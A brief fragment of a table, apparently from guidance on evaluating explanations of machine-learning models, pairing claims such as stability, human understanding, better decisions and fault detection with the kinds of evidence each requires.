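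| The explanation is stable | Repeated runs and harmless changes, with a search for the worst case if the claim covers every case |
| People understand the model | Better predictions of its output on new inputs than people make without the explanation |
| People decide better | Intended users doing the real task, or one known to predict it, compared with groups that have no explanation and a placebo |
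| People reliably notice faults | Planted faults that users don't know about, clean models, and a detection rate for each fault |
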